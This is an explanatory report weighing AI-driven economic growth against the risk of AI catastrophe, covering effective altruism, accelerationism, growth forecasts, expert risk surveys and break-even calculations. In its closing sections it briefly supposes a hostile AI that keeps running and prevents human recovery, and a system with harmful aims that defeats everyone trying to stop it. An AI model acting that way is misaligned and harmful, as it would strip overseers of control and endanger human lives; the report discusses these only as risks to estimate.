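# Economic growth against the risk of AI catastrophe: the dispute between effective altruists and accelerationists, and how much risk growth can justify

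## The two camps and where they disagree

Advanced AI may raise economic growth, and it may also end or cripple civilisation. Two loose groups disagree about how to weigh these possibilities. Many effective altruists give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe, while growth-first advocates believe faster technological progress is the surest way to improve people's lives. A government can let AI developers go ahead, attach conditions, slow them down or try to stop them. Going ahead exposes everyone to whatever danger there is, but holding back leaves people poorer, and probably sicker, than they could have been. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains from going ahead equal the expected loss. Much of the dispute is about how high the break-even risk is and whether the actual risk exceeds it.

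The word "catastrophe" covers two different events. Collapse is the breakdown of civilisation, from which people may or may not recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a leading defender of growth, said in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (Wiblin 2018) that he saw at least a 10% chance of disaster within a thousand years. He meant a return to a much poorer and more violent stage, with survivors, so his figure can't be compared directly with a forecast of extinction.

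Effective altruists often define existential risk more broadly. Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, describes it as the prospect of permanently losing a future much better than the present. By that definition, a failure to grow could itself be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in February 2012, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, and took in Giving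 What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. EA's early work was mostly about global poverty. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites an estimate of about 340,000 lives saved through GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose top charities hand out malaria nets, medicine and vitamin A.

Effective altruists moved from malaria nets to AI by following their own method. If the aim is to do the most good per dollar, and people born later count as much as people alive now, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction can do more good than saving a great many lives today. Longtermism is the view that, in doing good, effects on the very distant future matter most. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years doesn't need longtermism to worry about it, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today. In practice, though, the two concerns go together. Pedersen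 and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, found that respondents who rated AI safety highly wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice as large a share of EA's resources as other respondents did.

The same survey series shows the shift toward AI risk. In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. By 2024 AI risk had caught up, with 35% of roughly 1,850 respondents calling it a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. Respondents would give about 37% of the movement's resources to people in need now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Their views on longtermism itself fell into two clusters, one for and one against.

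Effective altruism's attention has shifted to AI faster than its money has. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health has for years received much more money, in an interview carried by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Techdirt's title describes the same history in hostile terms. Within the movement, *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues instead that the movement should embrace the task of making the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) go well, and should look beyond traditional safety work.

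Survey evidence suggests that effective altruists' concern about AI is linked to their commitment to the movement more than to their age. Critics tend to picture the effective altruist who worries about AI as a very young man, which partly fits the movement as a whole. Nolan and Forlini report that 68.8% of respondents to the 2024 survey were men and that the average age was 32.4. The average was about 27 in 2014. Pedersen and Moss tested age, gender, ethnicity, student status, year of joining and engagement with the movement. Only engagement was substantially linked to how respondents would divide resources. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, and the rest gave 29.7%. Two years earlier, younger respondents had favored longtermist causes somewhat more, so age may matter a little. The survey is also voluntary, and less committed members probably answer it less often.

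### Progress studies and accelerationism

Progress studies, one of the two main parts of the growth side, is a loose movement that studies what causes economic and scientific progress and how to speed it up. Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, named it in a 2019 magazine article. According to Daniel, its members fear above all that science is slowing, that ideas are getting harder to find and that growth may soon end. Longtermist effective altruists agree with them that the Industrial Revolution did enormous good, but they also count the hydrogen bomb as a turning point, because it first gave people the means to destroy themselves. They therefore prefer "differential progress", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

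Accelerationism, or e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism", a play on EA), is the view that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. It began on social media in 2022. Its best-known text is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. Andreessen holds that societies grow or die and that technology can solve nearly any material problem. He argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he likens those deaths to murder. He counts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes. The manifesto doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so it gives a reader who puts the danger at 5% little to argue with.

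Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute and belongs to the progress studies movement, made a similar complaint in his essay *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*. He likes the boldness of e/acc but sees little in it beyond "memes and vibes", and he thinks effective altruism dwells too much on what might go wrong. He argues instead for what he calls solutionism, the view that problems are real and people can solve them. On this view, safety is part of progress because engineers and good governance achieve it. In a follow-up note, he added that the essay was not a case against EA or concern about existential risk.

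He does differ in his comments under Daniel's post, where he says that he is not an altruist, is more interested in actual lives than potential ones, and suspects that speeding up may reduce catastrophic risk better than slowing down would. He also grants that material progress has run dangerously far ahead of moral and social progress. Differential progress appeals to him in principle, but he cannot tell what anyone would do to bring it about. That objection has force because supporters of differential progress admit in the same discussion that their choices of what to speed up and what to slow down are speculative.

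### Cowen's argument for growth

The most careful case for growth starts from premises that longtermists share. In his book *Stubborn Attachments* (October 2018), Cowen argues that a society should hold fast only to sustainable economic growth and near-absolute human rights. He summarised the argument in *The Case for the Longer Term*.

Cowen starts from the problem that most policies help some people and hurt others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. He argues that this difficulty almost disappears when differences in wealth are large. Life in Denmark is better for virtually everyone today than it was in 1930. If much greater wealth is plainly good, then so are the policies that lead to it, and small differences in growth compound into large differences in wealth. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990,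 it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. Two extra points of growth a year triple income after 55.5 years.

Cowen's measure of wealth adjusts GDP for leisure and environmental damage. He values growth partly for the creativity and discovery that come with it. In his view, rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of growth, though he says little about which rights.

The argument also depends on giving weight to the distant future. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less than present ones. Firms need one to judge cash flows, but Cowen told Wiblin that applying a rate of 5% or 7% to well-being across centuries can make a nickel today worth more than the survival of the world hundreds of years from now. He therefore puts the rate for well-being at or near zero, as do most longtermists. He presents his book as an attempt to "revise and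 improve" effective altruism, which in his experience gives growth too little attention.

Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, accepted nearly all of this but asked why people should work on raising the growth rate rather than on making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covers survival, and that growth and stability mostly go together. He argued that poor societies fall to invaders or cannot cope with drought, and that a stagnant America would cut science and defence. Wiblin replied that plenty of people already have a financial reason to raise growth, while far fewer work on preventing war between great powers, so an extra person does more good there. He also feared that technology was advancing faster than the institutions that have to control it. Cowen replied that most recent growth in the world economy had come from better management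 and better institutions. This is a reasonable answer about China and India catching up, but it has less bearing on a new technology at the frontier, which was Wiblin's concern.

Two people who both refuse to discount the future can still have different priorities, largely because they disagree about how long civilisation will last. A contributor to the discussion under Daniel's post quotes a talk in which Cowen gave advanced civilisation perhaps another 600 or 700 years. Over 500 years, growth at 3% instead of 2% means about 21 doublings instead of 14, which makes people roughly a hundred times richer. Daniel argues that if civilisation could last for billions of years, even tiny changes in the chance of survival matter far more than faster growth, because physical limits stop exponential growth early on and a head start of a few centuries makes little difference. Pessimism about survival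 therefore favours growth, but only up to a point, as Cowen accepts. He told Wiblin that if the end may come quite soon, there is no long horizon left to appeal to, and maximising growth is no longer the right rule.

Cowen's position on AI also relies on a claim about rivalry with China, which has little to do with the ethics of growth. In a talk of December 2022, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he said he could see the case for stopping AI altogether if someone had a magic wand, but that nobody has one. He said the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first, and he wanted the United States to go "full steam ahead". A reader could accept all of *Stubborn Attachments* and still reject that conclusion if they believe the two governments can reach an agreement.

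### The quarrel of 2026

By 2026 the labels had become a poor guide to people's positions. In July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on the government to slow automated AI development. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, added loud warnings, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. The growth-first camp might have expected the people building the technology to be its allies.

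Officials blamed effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Nolan and Forlini report, and a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published by the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper, makes the fullest version of the charge, alleging a premeditated campaign. Two nonprofits did give the open letter organisational support, but much of the evidence for secret coordination consists of past jobs, political donations, shared funders and accounts on an EA web forum. These links show that people know and fund one another, but not that they planned the affair. Wang also calls Crawford an effective altruist,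 which contradicts Crawford's own account of himself.

At the same time, other critics attacked EA for the opposite fault. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says its IPO will bring billions into the movement. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objects to the new fortunes of staff who are effective altruists or sympathise with them. From the left, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacob Davis, Jacobin, 2026) complains that more and more of the money goes to other effective altruists.

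Some of the ties are real. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at the company, though her brother Dario now distances himself from the movement. Many effective altruists took jobs at AI companies because they believed the technology was both promising and dangerous. Such people can sincerely want slower development and also grow rich from fast development. The two criticisms are therefore less contradictory than they look, but neither helps establish whether AI is dangerous.

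Membership in a camp also predicts a person's opinions poorly. Olvera writes that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Olvera adds that EA money was the first major funding for the YIMBY movement, a strongly pro-growth cause that campaigns to build more housing. Many people outside EA are also worried about AI. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices in a debate that others divide into two sides.

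### Six questions

A policymaker gets further by asking what each person believes about six separate matters than by asking which camp the person belongs to.

1. *How much growth will AI bring?* This is a factual question, and enthusiasm for growth does not settle it. Cowen himself forecasts only a modest boost.
2. *How likely is a catastrophe?* The matter is again one of fact, but nobody has a record of past cases to count. Some in progress studies doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on future inventions at all, and Cowen has asked why those who expect disaster do not invest accordingly.
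3. *Is standing still safe?* State risk recurs every year for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology; nuclear war is an example. Transition risk is the one-off risk from bringing a new technology into being. If AI would help to end some state risks, delay has dangers of its own. How large they are is a matter of fact.
4. *Do future people count?* On a person-affecting view only the interests of people who already exist matter. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in future. No experiment can decide between them, since the disagreement is about values. Crawford leans towards the living and calls the problem unresolved in his own mind.
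5. *Can anyone slow AI down?* Cowen thinks a global halt is off the table. Others take the danger from less careful rivals as a reason to work harder on international cooperation. Both are making predictions about how governments and companies will behave.
6. *Who decides?* Experts, voters, company boards and foreign governments all have some claim, and the people exposed to the risk are not always those who gain. Which claim should prevail is mainly a question of values, though evidence about who judges risks well is relevant.

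The usual mistake is to confuse the two kinds of question, and an example calculated for this report shows the effect. Suppose AI would permanently raise everyone's welfare by a fifth. Building it now carries some chance of immediately killing everyone, and waiting twenty years removes that chance. The population stays constant and future welfare is not discounted. If only people now alive count, each has forty more years to live, and present welfare is 1 unit a year, going ahead yields 48 units per person if all goes well (forty years at 1.2). Waiting yields 44 (twenty years at 1, then twenty at 1.2). Going ahead is therefore better if the chance of catastrophe is below 4/48, or about 8%. If everyone who will live in the next thousand years counts, the totals become 1,200 and 1,196 for each place in the population, and the break-even risk drops to 4/1,200, or about 0.3%.

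Two advisers who agree that the risk is 2% would then give opposite advice because they differ about whose lives to count, and no amount of research on AI would reconcile them. But if a rival country will build the same system whatever the government does, waiting no longer removes the danger. The adviser who wanted to wait then loses most of the reason to do so, even though their view about future people hasn't changed.

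## Estimating how much growth is at stake

The growth at stake in a decision about AI is the difference between income if developers take the risky step and income if they don't. The usual mistake is to count all future growth as the gain. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth of 2%. After thirty years people are about 112% richer than today, but they would have been 82% richer without AI. Crediting AI with the whole rise overstates its contribution by a factor of almost four.

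The path without the risky step still includes AI, because a government that stops companies from training more powerful models doesn't take away the ones people already use. The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks businesses so far use only a small part of what existing models can do, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If he is right, productivity would keep rising for some time even if the models never improved again, and that growth would occur on both paths.

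Estimates can also understate the gain from AI by assuming that 2% growth would continue without it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, raises this problem in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. New ideas in any one field get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without those inventions. If AI is the next such invention, it could bring a large benefit by keeping growth from slowing, even if the growth rate never rises.

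### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at a conference in 2024. He thinks government, healthcare, education and nonprofits, which by his rough count make up about half of the American economy, will use AI badly, and that better-run competitors would need perhaps thirty years to replace them. Rapid growth in the other half also raises costs in the slow half (economists call this cost disease), because a barber's pay has to keep up with what the barber could earn elsewhere.

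Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, which AI would end, since every barbershop could have a thousand times the staff. Cowen answered that when intelligence becomes plentiful, output depends more on whatever is still scarce, such as energy or permission from regulators. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce. A drug that now takes twenty years might take ten, but it would still have to go through clinical trials. He also expects growing opposition from people who don't want their world to change.

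This is a good reason to doubt growth of 20% or more, but Cowen's figure of half a point doesn't follow from it, and he offered no calculation for that figure. He did note that interest rates and share prices also showed no sign of an explosion in growth. Patel's best counterexample was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades despite many bad institutions. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 a head, and the United States has nobody to catch up with.

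### Jones's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model around a similar idea. Production consists of many tasks, and all of them are necessary. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the tasks that people still do slowly hold everything back. These are the "weak links". If machines could do, without limit, all the tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, GDP would be multiplied by:

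(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of about 19% if σ is 0.3, 50% if it is 0.5, and 238% if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar result from Jones's article, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%. The conclusion that AI will add little to GDP for a long time depends heavily on σ being low.

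Those are one-off gains. For growth to speed up and stay fast, machines have to take over more and more tasks, including some of the work of finding new ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in two versions:

- *Past patterns continue.* Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth.
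- *All machines improve like computers.* The gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones expects an outcome between such extremes. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has removed almost all the weak links, which may take decades.

There are two reasons to trust the model's mechanism more than its numbers. First, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Second, the faster version of the model begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early.

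Even someone who accepts the model may not be able to tell which future is coming, because in the version that continues past patterns, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that the paths separate completely. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the working-paper version of his article, Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Output rises only when nearly every link is stronger, but an attacker needs to break only one, for instance by hacking the financial system.

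Jones now works for Anthropic, an AI company. He disclosed with the article that Anthropic approached him when it was already in proof, and that he would be a paid employee from 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, confirms that he joined The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The job is unlikely to have shaped the article, given the timing, and a forecast of slow growth does little to promote AI. However, he does his later work on the subject as an employee of an AI company.

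### Growth after AI automates research

Explosive growth would come from a feedback loop between ideas and computers. The supply of new ideas now depends on the number of human researchers, which rises slowly. If AI could do all research tasks, the number of researchers would instead depend on how many computers the economy could build. New ideas would raise output, higher output would pay for more computers, and those computers would produce more ideas. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, shows that growth can then explode if each discovery makes the next one easier. It can also explode if discoveries get harder. Jones and Tonetti assume they do, but growth still explodes in the computer version of their model because the machines improve fast enough to compensate.

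The evidence for this forecast is mostly about what AI can do. Jones cites tests by METR, an independent evaluator, of how long a software task AI can complete half the time. Measured by the time a person would need, that length rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in mid-2024 and 12 hours in mid-2026. But the computer on an economist's desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, and growth has stayed near 2%. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but the economist still has to decide which one to invert. Defenders of explosive growth have to argue that AI will soon make such decisions too.

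Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) takes this line and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In that account, robots will match a typical worker at general labour by around the end of this decade, after which human labour will no longer be the weak link and a low σ will stop mattering. The forecast therefore depends on when capable robots arrive, and Jones's slower version implies the 2040s or later. Growth of 30% is more plausible if robot hardware is an ordinary engineering problem. Some limits would remain, such as energy, so the forecast also depends on how fast the world can build power stations.

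### Why the forecasters don't converge

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Those listed in Cunningham (2025) include 0.07% from Daron Acemoglu and 18% from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. All three are economists, so the split between cautious economists and excited technologists has exceptions.

Paying forecasters and giving them time to study each other's arguments has not closed the gap between them. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. The organisers shared the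 two groups' arguments and offered rewards for predicting the other side's answers. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably stay close to their initial beliefs. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who already holds one set of assumptions has little reason to give it up.

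Better tests of AI may not settle how much growth is at stake. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Bayesian Investor's disagreement with Jones is partly an exception, because it depends on when robots will be good enough. It is more practical for a policymaker to weight several forecasts than to wait for the experts to agree, which could take decades.

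### What the statistics show so far

So far AI has affected spending much more visibly than productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one that had no data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment was imported. Including the spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. In the model, most of this effect would disappear if the boom ended, so it is weak evidence about lasting growth. Furman sees signs of higher productivity from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

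Investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But Furman pointed out that without the investment boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, perhaps making up half of the lost growth.

Other measurements also show a small effect on productivity. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* makes a similar case. Output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a measure that removes the effects of extra equipment, and of working people and machines harder, rose by 0.07%.

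These numbers are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed growth, but much weaker evidence against forecasts about 2040, since firms can take a long time to adapt to a new technology. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Furman told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while some others are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how. He expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, a bigger increase than Cowen expects but far from explosive growth.

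### What a one-year delay costs

Most proposals to slow AI would postpone the economic gains, so the loss to estimate is usually the loss from a delay. The table compares Cowen's forecast with growth of 10% a year.

| | Half a point extra for 30 years | 10% growth for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Final income without AI | 1.82 | 2.23 |
| Final income with AI | 2.12 | 54.6 |
| Final income with AI a year late | 2.11 | 50.4 |
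| Final income lost through the delay | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Total lost over the whole period | 0.22 | 41 |

*Own calculation. Today's yearly income is 1. Income grows 2% a year without AI, growth compounds continuously, and the delay postpones the faster growth by exactly one year. With yearly compounding, 10% growth for 40 years would multiply income by 45.*

Under Cowen's forecast, AI makes income about 16% higher after thirty years than it would be without AI. Delaying AI by a year would cost each person about eleven weeks of today's income, spread over three decades. Giving up the extra growth for the whole thirty years would cost sixteen times as much, so treating a pause as a cancellation is a serious error. If AI instead raised income once, by 19%, a year's delay would cost 19% of one year's income and have no lasting effect.

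With 10% growth, income grows about 55-fold, and the same delay costs 41 years of today's income. Only about 1.3 years' worth of that loss falls in the first decade. Most of it comes when people are many times richer than today and an extra dollar is worth much less to them.

Averaging the two forecasts hides how much of the expected gain comes from the less likely one. Suppose a policymaker gives Cowen's forecast a 90% chance and 10% growth a 10% chance. More than nine-tenths of the expected gain in income after forty years then comes from the 10% growth forecast. That forecast also assumes AI that can replace human researchers, which is more dangerous than the AI Cowen has in mind. The policymaker should therefore estimate the risk separately for each forecast, rather than weigh the gains from 10% growth against the dangers of the AI in Cowen's forecast.

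## Estimating the risk of collapse

To judge a measure, a policymaker needs to know how much it changes the probability of catastrophe over a stated period. Most of the public argument is instead about "p(doom)", the total probability a person gives to AI ending in disaster. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A government can't decide from this estimate whether to license large data centres, because the risk might be 50% with or without licences.

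Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 9%. In a world of 8 billion people, that one-point reduction avoids about 80 million expected deaths. Crediting the measure with the whole 10% would overstate its benefit tenfold. The remaining 9% is no reason to dismiss it, since a cut from 50% to 49% avoids just as many expected deaths. The total risk still limits how much a measure can remove, so someone who puts it at 0.1% can't expect a reduction of a full point. And if a measure removes a tenth of the risk, the reduction is one point for someone who starts at 10% and a fifth of a point for someone who starts at 2%.

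The period an estimate covers matters because a measure may only postpone a disaster. If a law delays a catastrophe from 2029 to 2034, an estimate that stops at 2030 will count the victims as saved.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for that question, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, gives a result from 2024. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see one another's views. The Longitudinal Expert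 AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's latest answers on catastrophe.

| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | More than half gave at least 10% |
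| 59 people at a summit for existential-risk specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, middle half 14% to 50%, full range 5% to 95% |
| 272 AI experts (MIT) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk |
| LEAP's AI experts, May and June 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

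The researchers' estimates may have risen between 2023 and 2024, but the wording of the question could explain part of the change. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question produced similar medians in 2023, and one of them was already 10%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can favour that policy while holding very different estimates of the risk.

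Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion, about three times the researchers' mean, though the question was slightly different. People who already fear AI are more likely to attend such an event, and far more likely to make a career of working on existential risk. The conference researchers are less selected for that fear, but skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

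The estimates depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figure was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The MIT threshold is closer to the smaller event, because a very expensive cyberattack would meet it, so its 10% figure is not an estimate of the risk of collapse.

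Medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, excluding the few people who answered zero, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

LEAP's conditional forecasts are the most useful of these for policy because they compare two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one. The median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one, and by 2100 the gap is eight percentage points. A policy could reduce the risk by the full eight points only if it turned certain rapid progress into certain slow progress.

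A more modest measure might lower the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40%. The risk by 2100 would then fall by 0.8 points, from 6% to 5.2% (own calculation, which ignores LEAP's intermediate scenario and treats the medians as one person's beliefs). This assumes that speed itself causes the whole difference in risk between rapid and slow progress. Forecasting Research Institute panellists argued that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But someone told to imagine slow progress until 2030 may also conclude that AI will never become very powerful, and a law couldn't make that true. If speed explains half the difference, the risk would fall by 0.4 points.

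### Recovery after a collapse

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors, so it would not be an extinction and might not even be a collapse. Disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control of their future, is a separate outcome. One of the specialists at the February summit saw a significant chance of it but put the probability of extinction below 10%.

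Recovery from a collapse is plausible, but there is no record from which to calculate its probability, because no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in a few years, and Europe recovered over the following centuries without losing its main technologies. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have libraries, improved crops and metal that had already been mined. But medieval farmers didn't depend on electricity or factory-made fertiliser, and people rebuilding industry would find much of the easily reached coal and oil gone.

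The chance of recovery also depends on what caused the collapse. If terrorists used AI to design a plague, the survivors could rebuild once it ended, but a hostile AI that was still running could prevent recovery.

Forecasters have sometimes defined permanent collapse very strictly. In the follow-up to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as existential only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A collapse that lasted ten thousand years would not count.

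How much recovery reduces the loss from a collapse depends on whose lives count. Suppose a collapse halves total welfare, including the welfare lost by the people it kills, with an 80% chance of full recovery after 200 years and a 20% chance of none. If total welfare would otherwise be one unit a year for a thousand years, extinction loses 1,000 units. The collapse loses 100 units with recovery and 500 without, an average of 180, so a 10% risk of collapse is as bad as a 1.8% risk of extinction. For people now alive, with forty years left, extinction loses 40 units and the collapse loses 20 whether or not their descendants recover, so the same 10% risk is as bad as a 5% risk of extinction (own calculation). Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore worry about collapse almost regardless of the chance of recovery, but for a longtermist that chance is one of the most important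 unknowns.

### The case for low estimates

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted AI disaster scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but stood by his claim that most of the scenarios are "preposterous". He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

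Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his case does not need so strong a claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just below the human level. He points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 then did this easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Alexander adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting, much as mental abilities are correlated in people and in rats.

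Alexander is clearly right about the trend in AI's abilities. But a dangerous AI would still need to run experiments, which could slow it as clinical trials slow a new drug, though this wouldn't make it safe. To cause a catastrophe, a highly intelligent system would also have to have harmful aims, or serve people who do, and it would have to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Two people may agree that AI has an 80% chance of surpassing humans. If one puts the chance of the first condition at 60% and the second at 50%, the risk is 24%. If the other puts them at 25% and 10%, it is 2% (own calculation). Better benchmark scores would do little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

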